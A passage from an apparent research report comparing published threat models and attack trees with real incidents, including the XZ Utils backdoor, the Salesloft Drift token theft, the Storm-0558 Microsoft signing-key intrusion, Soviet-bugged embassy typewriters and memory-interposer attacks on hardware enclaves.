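  - Publish a new package, for instance under a name that resembles a popular one
  - Infect an existing package (OR)
    - Change its source code (OR)
      - Propose a harmful change that a maintainer accepts
      - Use a maintainer's stolen or weak password
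      - Become a maintainer through social engineering
    - Tamper with the build
    - Tamper with the site that distributes it

The branch about becoming a maintainer came from a real case. Somebody asked the developer of the event-stream package to hand over its maintenance, and the developer agreed. At the time, 1,600 other packages used event-stream, and people downloaded it about 1.5 million times a week.

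The researchers added a branch whenever an attack did not fit the tree, so the tree necessarily covered the attacks they had collected and understood. They acknowledge that it leaves out any attack nobody had yet observed or described.

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) expanded this tree from 19 attack vectors, or ways of inserting malicious code, to 107. It drew on 183 scientific works, as well as news reports and blogs, and linked the vectors to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023) raised the count to 117, using 370 sources.

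Both versions include becoming a maintainer. The 2022 paper also explains why this might work. Open-source projects often don't know their contributors' real names, and an anonymous account can become a maintainer by making good contributions. Projects with little funding are especially susceptible to social engineering.

Of the 17 experts who assessed the 2022 tree, 12 agreed that it was complete, but Ladisa and colleagues thought new kinds of attack were very likely to emerge.

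### How Jia Tan took over

In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small fixes to the XZ Utils mailing list, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Jia Tan eventually wrote more than 500 patches for several projects.

From early 2022, several presumably fake accounts repeatedly pressed the lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept Jia Tan's contributions, according to the security company ReversingLabs. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) recounts that Jia Tan also called for more maintainers, reviewed other people's code and gradually took over managing the project's community. Between mid-2022 and early 2023, the Jia Tan account became a co-maintainer and could change the code directly.

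In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed a feature that the back door later relied on. *Wolves in the Repository* leaves open whether this was part of the plan. The account was fairly new and had done little else on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. It contributed nothing after the back door was discovered. In January 2024, Jia Tan also gained control of the project's website.

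The first release with the back door, version 5.6.0, came out on 24 February 2024, and the second, 5.6.1, on 9 March. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains. Compression software needs odd and damaged files for its tests, so unreadable test files looked normal. The back door also needed altered build instructions, which were only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that distributors download to build their own packages. When a distributor built XZ Utils from one of these archives, the instructions extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished library.

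The attack targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH, the usual program for this, does not need XZ Utils, but Debian and some other distributions had modified it so that it loaded the XZ Utils library. A threat model of the original OpenSSH would therefore have left the library out. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the back door let the attacker run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in.

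### A slow login

The engineer Andres Freund found the back door by chance. On a development version of Debian, he noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors. Freund (2024) says in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to the original project. He published his findings on 29 March, almost five weeks after the first malicious release.

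The attackers had already seen the Valgrind errors that appeared in early March, and Jia Tan updated the two test files before the second release. If the back door had used less processor time, it would probably have gone undetected for longer. A release of Fedora, another Linux distribution, already contained it when Freund sent his message.

### The attack compared with the trees

The table compares each step with the branches that researchers had published before it.

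| Step in the attack | Closest earlier description | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Earning trust with useful patches, from late 2021 | Ohm and colleagues mention attackers who pose as ordinary contributors | Partly; they expected a harmful change, not years of good ones |
| Becoming a maintainer, 2022–2023 | "Become maintainer" through social engineering, in the 2020 tree | Closely |
| Hiding code in test files, 2024 | Changing a package's source code, in the 2020 tree | In general; the disguise was different from the examples given |
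| Adding a further part to the release archives, 2024 | Tampering with the build or distributing a malicious version as a maintainer, in the 2022 tree | In general |
| Running inside the SSH server, 2024 | Code that runs when the infected software is in use, in the second 2020 tree | In general |

The step that gave the attackers control is the closest match. Ohm and colleagues published it in May 2020, more than a year before Jia Tan's first patch, and it is much more specific than a heading such as "subvert software", so it counts as anticipated under the rule used for every case here. Christopher Robinson, who chaired the technical advisory council of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), took a similar view of the whole operation, telling DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) that "the attack itself is not novel".

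The trees were less helpful about the technical details. Ohm and colleagues' second tree includes malicious code in tests, but they saw this mainly as a danger to developers who run the tests. The XZ back door used test files only as a hiding place and ran on other people's servers.

Neither tree could show the whole attack path, because both contain only OR nodes. Ladisa and colleagues chose this structure so that each incident would belong to exactly one branch. The XZ attackers, however, needed a maintainer's privileges, the hidden code, the altered release archive and a version of OpenSSH that loaded the library, all together. The trees work well as a catalogue of options, but an analyst would have had to add AND nodes to find the path.

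### Why the warning did not prevent the attack

The takeover is best classified as "listed but not acted on", although the list belonged to researchers and Collin may never have seen it. It is not publicly known whether his project or the distributors had their own threat models. A maintainer elsewhere may have read about event-stream and turned down a suspicious offer of help, but an attack prevented this way would probably not appear in the literature.

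Anyone who ranked the branches by frequency would have put becoming a maintainer far down the list. Of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues collected, 61% imitated the name of an existing package. Becoming a maintainer takes much longer and was correspondingly rare.

The recommended safeguards also depended heavily on honest maintainers. The 17 experts rated reviewing proposed changes the most useful of 33 safeguards, at an average of 4.6 out of 5. Review works against a malicious contributor, but at XZ Utils the attacker was one of the reviewers. The 2022 paper excluded insiders and assumed that attackers begin without special access. Jia Tan began that way in 2021 but had gained special access by 2024.

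Comparing the release archives with the public code might have exposed the back door. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* identifies the handover of control as the root cause, but adds that nobody could reproduce the release files from the public code. If distributors had built the archives from that code themselves, the part needed to activate the back door would have been missing. The attackers could have put that part in the public code too, but somebody might then have read it. Experts knew that such checks were valuable and expensive. Ten of the 17 gave the highest usefulness score to reproducible builds, which rely on the same kind of comparison, and 12 rated their cost as 4 or 5 out of 5.

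Companies that use open-source software were in a weak position to act. Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 developers about the main types of attack. Depending on the type, 64% to 90% had heard of it, but for all but one type, most did not know whether they had any protection. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a collection of packages that several people must review before release. This would end reliance on a single maintainer, but somebody would have to find and pay the reviewers, and a shortage of help had made Collin vulnerable.

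### Salesloft Drift and access held by a supplier

An intruder can also exploit a supplier without tampering with its software. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies connect to Salesforce, the cloud service where they keep customer records. A company authorises Drift once, and Salesforce issues an OAuth token, a digital key that Drift presents whenever it needs the records. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that a thief with the token needs neither a password nor a second login code.

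From 8 to 18 August 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the operation for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The intruders searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

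A customer's attack graph would not have shown this route. The tokens belonged to a connection between two outside companies, and the records were in Salesforce's cloud. The intruders did not have to enter the customer's network, and Larsen and colleagues say the problem did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A scanner would have found nothing on the customer's machines about this route to pass on to a program such as MulVAL.

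An analyst could have added the route by hand. The graph would have needed the fact that Drift can read the company's Salesforce records and a rule that an intruder at a partner can use the partner's access. That rule describes the "trusted relationship" technique, which Tayouri and colleagues found missing from MulVAL's published rules. The stolen keys could then have led back into systems the graph did cover, but the graph would have shown this only if the analyst had allowed for an intruder who starts with a valid key.

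The public record does not show why any particular customer's model would have missed this attack. A graph limited to the customer's own machines misses the route because it lies outside the graph's boundary. If a wider model listed Drift as an approved service but included no attacks beneath it, the modelers assumed that no attack would come through Drift.

Even the supplier, Salesloft, did not know the full extent of the compromise at first. When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft had indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later, Google reported that the intruders had also used Drift Email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the service as potentially stolen.

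Customers could see in Drift's settings which services they had connected to it. For each connection, an analyst could have asked what an intruder with Drift's access would be able to read or change. Answering this does not require knowing how somebody might break into Salesloft. Similarly, a customer could have put a firewall around Orion without foreseeing SUNSPOT.

### The axios compromise of March 2026

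Intruders can take over a maintainer's role much faster than Jia Tan did. In March 2026, intruders tricked a maintainer of axios, a very popular JavaScript package, and gained control of the maintainer's account. They then published new versions that brought in a malicious package, which installed a back door. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) describes the incident for Google, which attributes it to North Korea.

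The malicious versions of axios were available for less than three hours on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. But people download axios more than 100 million times a week, which at a steady rate is about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, although many would have been older, safe versions. Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

The 2020 attack tree included taking over a maintainer's account, and Ladisa and colleagues described this in 2022 as the second most common method, after imitating a package's name.

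Researchers had also suggested defences years earlier. Ohm and colleagues found that 56% of the malicious packages ran their code during installation, and suggested switching off installation scripts. According to Vanderlee and Carrera, npm made this the default six years later, in July 2026. That same month, Dependabot, a tool that proposes software updates, began waiting three days by default before suggesting a new version.

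Waiting one day before installing a new version would have kept out the malicious axios releases. It would not have helped against the XZ back door, which went unnoticed for weeks, and a delay works only if someone else installs or examines the new version first.

Switching off installation scripts also has limits, because malicious code can arrive when a program imports a package. This happened in the coordinated compromise of the AsyncAPI packages on npm that Microsoft (2026) identified on 14 July 2026. The second tree from 2020 already had a branch for code that runs while the software is in use, and 43% of the packages in that study belonged to it.

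### How often suppliers are involved

Open-source compromises are growing quickly, while attacks like the one on SolarWinds remain rare. Vanderlee and Carrera report that OpenSSF's count of malicious open-source packages rose 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Better detection may explain some of this increase, and the figure counts packages, not victims. Google knew of only a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026 in which intruders tampered with a vendor's source code or update system.

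A rare attack can still be expensive. In one of those cases, North Korean intruders reportedly broke into a developer's computer at a cryptocurrency wallet provider. They altered the wallet's code so that it changed one client's transactions, and stole about $1.4 billion. They never directly accessed the client's systems, so a graph of those systems would not have shown this attack either.

The two best-known annual reports on breaches in general give very different figures. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR*, 2026), using data from 2025 (Verizon, 2026). A third party was involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 30% in the 2025 edition (Expert Insights, *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, 2026) and 15% in the 2024 edition (Security Management, *Verizon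 2025 DBIR*, 2025).

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, is based on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Among compromises of cloud systems, 17% began with the compromise of a third party, according to SecurityWeek. Deceptive phone calls were the most common starting point, at 23%.

Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* lists software flaws (32%), phishing (11%), an earlier compromise (10%) and stolen credentials (9%) as the four most common ways intruders got in across all of Mandiant's investigations. Third-party compromise is not among them, so if Mandiant counted it separately, its share was probably no higher than 9%.

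| Report | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Confirmed breaches in which a third party was involved | 48% |
| Verizon, 2025 edition | The same | 30% |
| Mandiant, cloud compromises | Intrusions that began with the compromise of a third party | 17% |
| Mandiant, all investigations | The same | Probably 9% or less |

The difference arises mainly because Verizon counts a third party's involvement in a breach, while Mandiant counts only how the intruder first got in. Suppose a criminal tricks an employee by phone and then steals the company's data from its hosting provider. Verizon could count this as a third-party breach, but Mandiant would put it under phone deception. Verizon's categories overlap for the same reason, so a breach can count towards both the 48% that involved a third party and the 31% that began with a software flaw.

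Verizon also defines third parties broadly. Tech.co's *Verizon Study* lists suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and IT support providers. The 48% therefore includes many breaches that have little in common with XZ Utils or Orion.

The samples differ as well. Mandiant's clients are organisations that called in investigators after a targeted attack, and its percentages leave out cases where nobody could establish how the intruder got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Verizon's collection is much larger, but a single attack with many victims can still shift its percentages. If each of the 700 organisations that Google linked to Drift counted as a separate breach, that one theft would make up about 3% of Verizon's total.

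Verizon's figure is more useful for deciding whether a threat model should include suppliers, because it also covers breaches in which the supplier played a role only later in the attack. Mandiant's is better for deciding where the attack paths should begin. Neither report records whether the victims had a threat model or whether it included the supplier.

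## The Microsoft signing key used by Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, spies used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, which Microsoft hosted. This is the closest public parallel to the theft of an AI model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), because the key was a small secret held by a company with ample money and expertise.

Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558 and considers them a Chinese espionage group. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and industry experts. It counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. They included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

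### What a signing key does

Microsoft's webmail relies on signed login tokens like those that intruders forged in the Orion campaign. Microsoft's identity service signs each token with a secret signing key, and the mail service checks the signature with a matching public key before opening the mailbox. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that anyone who gets the secret key can forge tokens that pass this check.

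The Orion intruders had stolen keys from individual customers, but Storm-0558 had a single key that worked for all of Microsoft's consumer accounts. Because of a programming error, the key also worked for almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, the mail service Microsoft sells to organisations.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Its consumer identity system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced the system's keys by hand, at long intervals. Microsoft had automated this in its newer system for organisations and planned to do the same for consumers. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid.

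The key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the separation broke down:

1. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and enterprise accounts in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both.
2. Developers who used this shared list had to check which kind of key had signed a token. Microsoft explained this in its documentation but did not build the check into the code libraries it supplied.
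3. In 2022, the developers of the mail system switched to the shared list. They assumed that the libraries made the check, so they did not add one.

From then on, the mail system accepted a token for a government mailbox even if it was signed with a consumer key. Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 discovered this. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft thinks the group may have found it by trial and error.

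### How the State Department noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that detected unusual mailbox access by comparing new activity in an access log with each application's normal behavior. On 16 June 2023, it produced several warnings. The activity could have been innocent, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

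Only customers with a premium licence could see this log, and few if any of the other victims had one. The intruders had been reading Commerce Department email since at least 6 June, but the department learned of it only when Microsoft called on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, which recorded only activity from that point on.

The State Department's alert monitored the mailboxes, which the intruders had to open however they got in, so the department did not have to foresee the theft of a Microsoft key. CISA later imitated the intruders' method and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving log entries.

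Investigators took ten days to identify that method. Microsoft first assumed that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's early advice, but the devices turned out to be irrelevant. Microsoft's analysts next considered a stolen enterprise key. On 26 June, they found that the tokens had been signed with the 2016 consumer key.

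### Three assumptions that failed together

In an attack tree, this route to government email would be an AND node, because the intruders needed a copy of the key, the key had to be valid, and the enterprise mail system had to accept it.

| Assumption | Reason to believe it | What happened | Would a threat model have treated it as settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft retires old keys | It planned to retire this one in March 2021 | It stopped replacing consumer keys that year | Only if the analyst relied on the plan and did not ask the staff |
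| Consumer keys cannot open enterprise accounts | Separate systems managed the two kinds of key | The mail system accepted both from 2022 | Very probably |
| The key cannot leave its environment | Microsoft isolated that network, and its policy was that keys stay there | Storm-0558 obtained the key, by unknown means | Probably |

Microsoft does not appear to have published a threat model of its consumer signing system, so the last column is a judgement. The second row has the best evidence, because the mail system's developers believed that something else was making the check. The investigators also suspected an enterprise key before a consumer one. A threat model that treated the two systems as separate would have been right in 2021 but wrong a year later, and its diagram would not have shown the change.

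Analysts can easily make the third assumption, as one participant in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study did. Microsoft had better reasons to be confident, including background checks, dedicated accounts and hardware login devices for staff who could enter the production network.

An analyst who saw all three conditions might still have dismissed the route as too unlikely. If each assumption had, to invent a figure, a 10% chance of being false, and they were independent, the chance that all three were false would be one in 1,000. But the failures did not have to occur at the same moment. The key stayed valid after its planned retirement and the mail system's error remained for a year or more, so an intruder could exploit the failures together even if they arose at different times. An intruder who already had the key also had a strong reason to look for systems that would accept it. Multiplying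 probabilities in this way would make almost any attack carried out over a long period look negligible.

Microsoft had reason to stop replacing the keys, since another outage could have disrupted service for a great many people. A threat model limited to intruders leaves out this risk. But the Board found that Microsoft had failed to prioritize an automatic replacement system, which would have reduced the conflict between security and reliability.

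### What other cloud providers had planned for

All three assumptions mattered so much because Microsoft's mail system took a valid signature as proof that Microsoft had issued the token. According to the Board, other large cloud providers had changed their designs to stop relying on this after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. The intruders in that campaign looked for the source code of login systems and for the places where companies managed those systems' keys. Google later linked Storm-0558 to the same group.

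Where it can, Google now records tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. It also replaces keys automatically where possible. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys and has every request signed for one specific action, so a thief could not use one key to access every customer's account.

These measures show that a company could plan for the theft of signing keys. But the Board collected the providers' own descriptions of them after the intrusion, and this report counts only earlier documents. CyberArk's 2017 description of forged tokens qualifies, but it covers only the general technique. No earlier public document seems to describe the route from a Microsoft consumer key to enterprise mail.

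The three assumptions therefore get different classifications. The separation of consumer and enterprise accounts is best classed as "assumed away", judging by what the developers believed. The old key is closer to "listed but not acted on", because Microsoft had planned to retire it and automate key replacement, although the public record doesn't show whether anybody had warned about theft. The theft of the key itself is "not known from the public record", and Microsoft apparently doesn't know how it happened either.

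### The explanation that Microsoft withdrew

In September 2023, Microsoft said its investigation was complete and described how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key. The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of its memory. Crash dumps should not contain keys, but a software error left the signing key in this one. Staff then moved the file to the corporate network's debugging environment, where engineers investigate crashes, and Microsoft's credential scans did not find the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

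Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft itself and called this the most probable mechanism. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government* dropped that caution and reported the leak into the crash dump as fact. The security company Wiz was more sceptical, writing in its *Storm-0558 Update* that Microsoft's post "raises as many questions as it answers."

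Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was wrong and told the Board in November 2023, but corrected it publicly only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft also clarified in the correction that the software error had affected whether the file could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key, and that moving such files was simply not forbidden, whereas the post had called it standard practice.

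The intruders' takeover of the engineer's account is better established. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers a corporate login. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The group used this access between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft knows of no other intrusion by this group into its network, so it suspects this one is connected to the key, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

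In the corrected post, Microsoft said its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors let the key out and the intruders found it through the engineer's account. But the Board reported that Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump theory more likely than others. The two statements may be compatible, because the key could have reached the debugging environment another way.

Nobody appears to have published a better answer since. In his opening statement at a June 2024 congressional hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson said "we still do not know" how the intruders got the key (House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, 2024). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, on new protections against the methods "that we suspect the actor used". By then, Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to specially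 protected virtual machines and was replacing keys automatically.

### Why an unexplained theft cannot be scored

While investigating the theft, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how it happened. In effect, the list was an OR node with 46 branches, written after the event by people who knew exactly what the intruders had taken. It included an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it, and an adversary with a quantum computer powerful enough to work the key out. When the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had not confirmed any of the hypotheses, and the true route may not be among them.

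Even if Microsoft released a complete threat model from 2020, nobody could say whether it had anticipated the theft. A branch about crash dumps would have anticipated it if the September 2023 account was right, but would be irrelevant if an insider took the key. The theft therefore can't count for or against threat models, but leaving out such cases can distort the results from the remaining ones.

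Suppose researchers examine 20 intrusions at organisations that had threat models. In eight, the intruder's path was in the model, in six it was not, and in the other six nobody could establish the path. If the researchers leave out the unexplained cases, recall is 8 out of 14, or 57%. The true figure could be anywhere from 40%, if the models missed all six unexplained paths, to 70%, if they contained them all.

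The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because unexplained intrusions, like undetected ones, are likely to include many paths that nobody was watching. Skilled intruders also know which records to avoid. Microsoft says Storm-0558 knew its targets' logging policies well. Key theft is also hard to trace because the thief takes only a copy and can wait before using it. If the theft happened in 2021, the intruders waited about two years, and Microsoft had deleted the relevant logs by the time anyone looked for them.

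For these reasons, the most skilled thefts are probably the most likely to remain unexplained, although there are no good figures on how often this happens. A careless thief can also go untraced if the victim keeps poor records, so an unexplained theft doesn't prove the thief was skilled. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. Such logs would have covered the whole period in which the 2016 key could have been stolen.

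The gap also matters to defenders because, as the Board points out, a company that doesn't know how it lost a key cannot know whether it has closed the way in. Microsoft's investigators sensibly gave each hypothesis to a team that tried to prove three things: that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. A company could work on the last two without knowing the true route, and before it has lost anything.

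### Midnight Blizzard, an intrusion with a known path

In January 2024, Microsoft discovered a different intrusion into its own corporate email, and this time the logs showed how it had happened. Microsoft calls the intruders Midnight Blizzard. They belong to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind the SolarWinds attack. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) sets out the path:

1. The intruders tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly and from many home internet addresses, to avoid setting off alarms.
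2. They got into an old account in a test environment, which did not require a second login code.
3. From there, they took over an old test application that had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems.
4. They created further applications and used the old one to give them access to all mailboxes.
5. They read the email of Microsoft employees.

None of this required a secret like the signing key. The missing login code and the application's permissions were settings that Microsoft could have looked up, and an attack graph built from them could have shown the path. Tools such as BloodHound do this kind of analysis, and Andy Robbins, who helped create it, explained the permission step to The Stack. To find the path, though, an analyst would have had to include an old test environment, which is easy to leave outside the system boundary because it contains nothing valuable itself.

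Microsoft could also respond more directly to this intrusion. It has since removed dormant environments of this kind, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack*. The public record doesn't show whether any Microsoft threat model contained the path, but a single document from before the intrusion could settle the question. To answer the same question about the stolen key, someone would first have to find out how Storm-0558 got it.

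## Side channels and tampered hardware

A side channel is information that a system leaks through its physical behaviour or timing instead of its intended outputs. For example, a burglar can tell that a family is away by watching their electricity meter. Similarly, if a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first few characters are right. Somebody who measures the delay can therefore work out the password character by character.

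Researchers have used side channels to recover secret keys from smart cards and similar devices since the 1990s, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). Keys can leak through power consumption, radio emissions, timing, light or sound. Analysts can easily overlook these unintended leaks because a STRIDE diagram shows the data that designers meant to send between parts of a system.

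### Sixteen bugged typewriters

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence used bugs in 16 IBM electric typewriters to pick up what staff typed at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad. The National Security Agency (NSA) found the bugs in an operation called GUNMAN and published a history of it, *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012).

The typewriters were Selectrics, which print with a ball that carries all the characters and turns to the right one before striking the ribbon. Small metal arms position the ball, with a different combination of movements for each character. The Soviets installed arms with magnets in their tips and hid sensors in a metal support bar to detect the movements. The bug stored up to eight characters at a time and sent them to a nearby listening post in a very short radio burst.

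The bugs combined a side channel with tampered hardware. The arms moved as a by-product of typing, but the Soviets had to change the parts before they could read that movement. In 1985, an expert in *Discover* magazine guessed that they had used a microphone in the room and a computer that measured how long the ball took to reach each character, which would have required no tampering. An NSA engineer who had studied the bugs thought this was a good idea but said the bugs used neither sound nor timing.

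Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters on their way to the embassy. NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each one.

### What the inspectors had checked

American inspectors examined typewriters in 1978, two years after the first bugged one was sent to Moscow. The technician assumed that any bug would draw power from the typewriter, so he x-rayed only the motor, switch and start capacitor. Maneki explains that the bugs of the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged, although by her own dates a mains-powered one had gone to Moscow in November 1977. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney in 1978 but never worked out what it was for.

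Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s. The bugs' radio bursts were too short for the older analysers to register, and the Soviets had the bugs transmit in the same frequency band as local television stations. They could also switch the bugs off by remote control when an inspection team was in the building.

NSA began its search only after a friendly government found a different Soviet bug in its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies this government as France, which found the bug in a teleprinter in Moscow in January 1983. In 1984, NSA replaced about ten tons of embassy equipment, took the old machines home and compared x-rays of each with a known standard. The searchers examined the cipher machines first, and many expected to find the bug there. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and decided to x-ray the whole machine. The inspector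 had x-rayed the switch, among other parts, in 1978, so his idea of where to look proved right for the later, mains-powered bugs.

No threat model of the embassy from the 1970s is public, but the 1978 inspection shows that somebody had considered a bugged typewriter. The technician looked for a bug that used the typewriter's own power, so the failure seems closest to a step missing from a listed branch. Better records would at least have shown how much damage the bugs did. The State Department destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not establish who had used the bugged typewriters. Microsoft similarly could not trace its stolen key because it had deleted the relevant logs.

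### An isolation that most processors did not provide

A computer runs many programs at once, and each relies on the processor to keep the others out of its memory. Cloud providers rely on the same isolation when they rent parts of one machine to different customers. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that together bypassed this isolation on most computers then in use.

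Since the 1990s, many processors have saved time by predicting which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If a prediction is wrong, or the program had no permission to read the data, the processor discards the result. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, but designers had treated it as if it had never happened. A program can detect these traces by timing how quickly data comes back. The Meltdown attack let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory this way, and the Spectre attack made other programs expose their own data.

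An attack graph from 2016 would have shown no path between two customers on the same machine unless a scanner had reported a flaw, and scanners could not report unpublished flaws. Attack trees presumably did no better, though hardly any from that time are public. In this report's terms, analysts had assumed the attack away, because nearly all of them modeled the processor as a trusted component. They could still have asked what would leak if the isolation between customers failed, and kept the most valuable secrets on unshared machines.

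### Attacks that vendors had already ruled out of scope

Some hardware makers write down which attacks they leave out. Intel and AMD sell processors for confidential computing, which encrypt part of a server's memory so that even the server's operator should not be able to read it. The protected area is called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement proving to a remote customer that a program is running inside the enclave.

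In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these products. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The encryption always produces the same scrambled result for the same data at the same address, so somebody who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needs | Cost of the equipment |
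|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Physical access | Up to about $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and high privileges | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |

The Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives a single range of $50 to $1,000 for both Battering RAM and WireTap. Schneier reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEE.fail takes about three minutes.

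In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe extracting attestation keys from Intel processors in fully updated machines. With such a key, they could produce a valid attestation for an unprotected program.

Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in a 2021 publication and that it did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of flaws. It added that some newer processors have a mode that offers more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also recommended running servers in secure premises, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), when the third attack appeared. AMD took that position too in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and again four weeks later in *Compromising Trusted Execution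 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying both times that it planned no fixes.

The vendors had therefore anticipated attacks by somebody with physical access and deliberately placed them outside the boundary. They accepted weaker encryption so that they could encrypt more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier version of Intel's enclaves for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version was meant to support up to 1 TB. The exclusion is also reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, as long as nobody has tampered with it on the way there. The embassy's typewriters, for example, were probably bugged before they reached the building.

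A vendor may still fix an attack it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes for a different physical attack, which it also considered outside its threat model.

### Customers who trusted the operator's machine

The exclusion caused more trouble for customers who bought the technology because they did not trust the server's operator. Chuang and colleagues give the example of blockchain networks that let anybody join with a server anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation. The person with physical access to such a server may be the attacker. On one system connected to the Ethereum blockchain, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without being noticed.

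Some of these projects had dismissed physical attacks as possible only in a laboratory with expensive equipment. Lee, Jung and colleagues had demonstrated another such attack in 2020 in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, so the general route had been public for five years. But earlier work cited costs of around $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues brought them below $1,000. A customer who had left the attack out because of its price could have recorded that reason and rechecked it every year or so. For these customers, "assumed away" is a better description than "outside the boundary", because their systems depended on a protection that the vendors said they did not offer.

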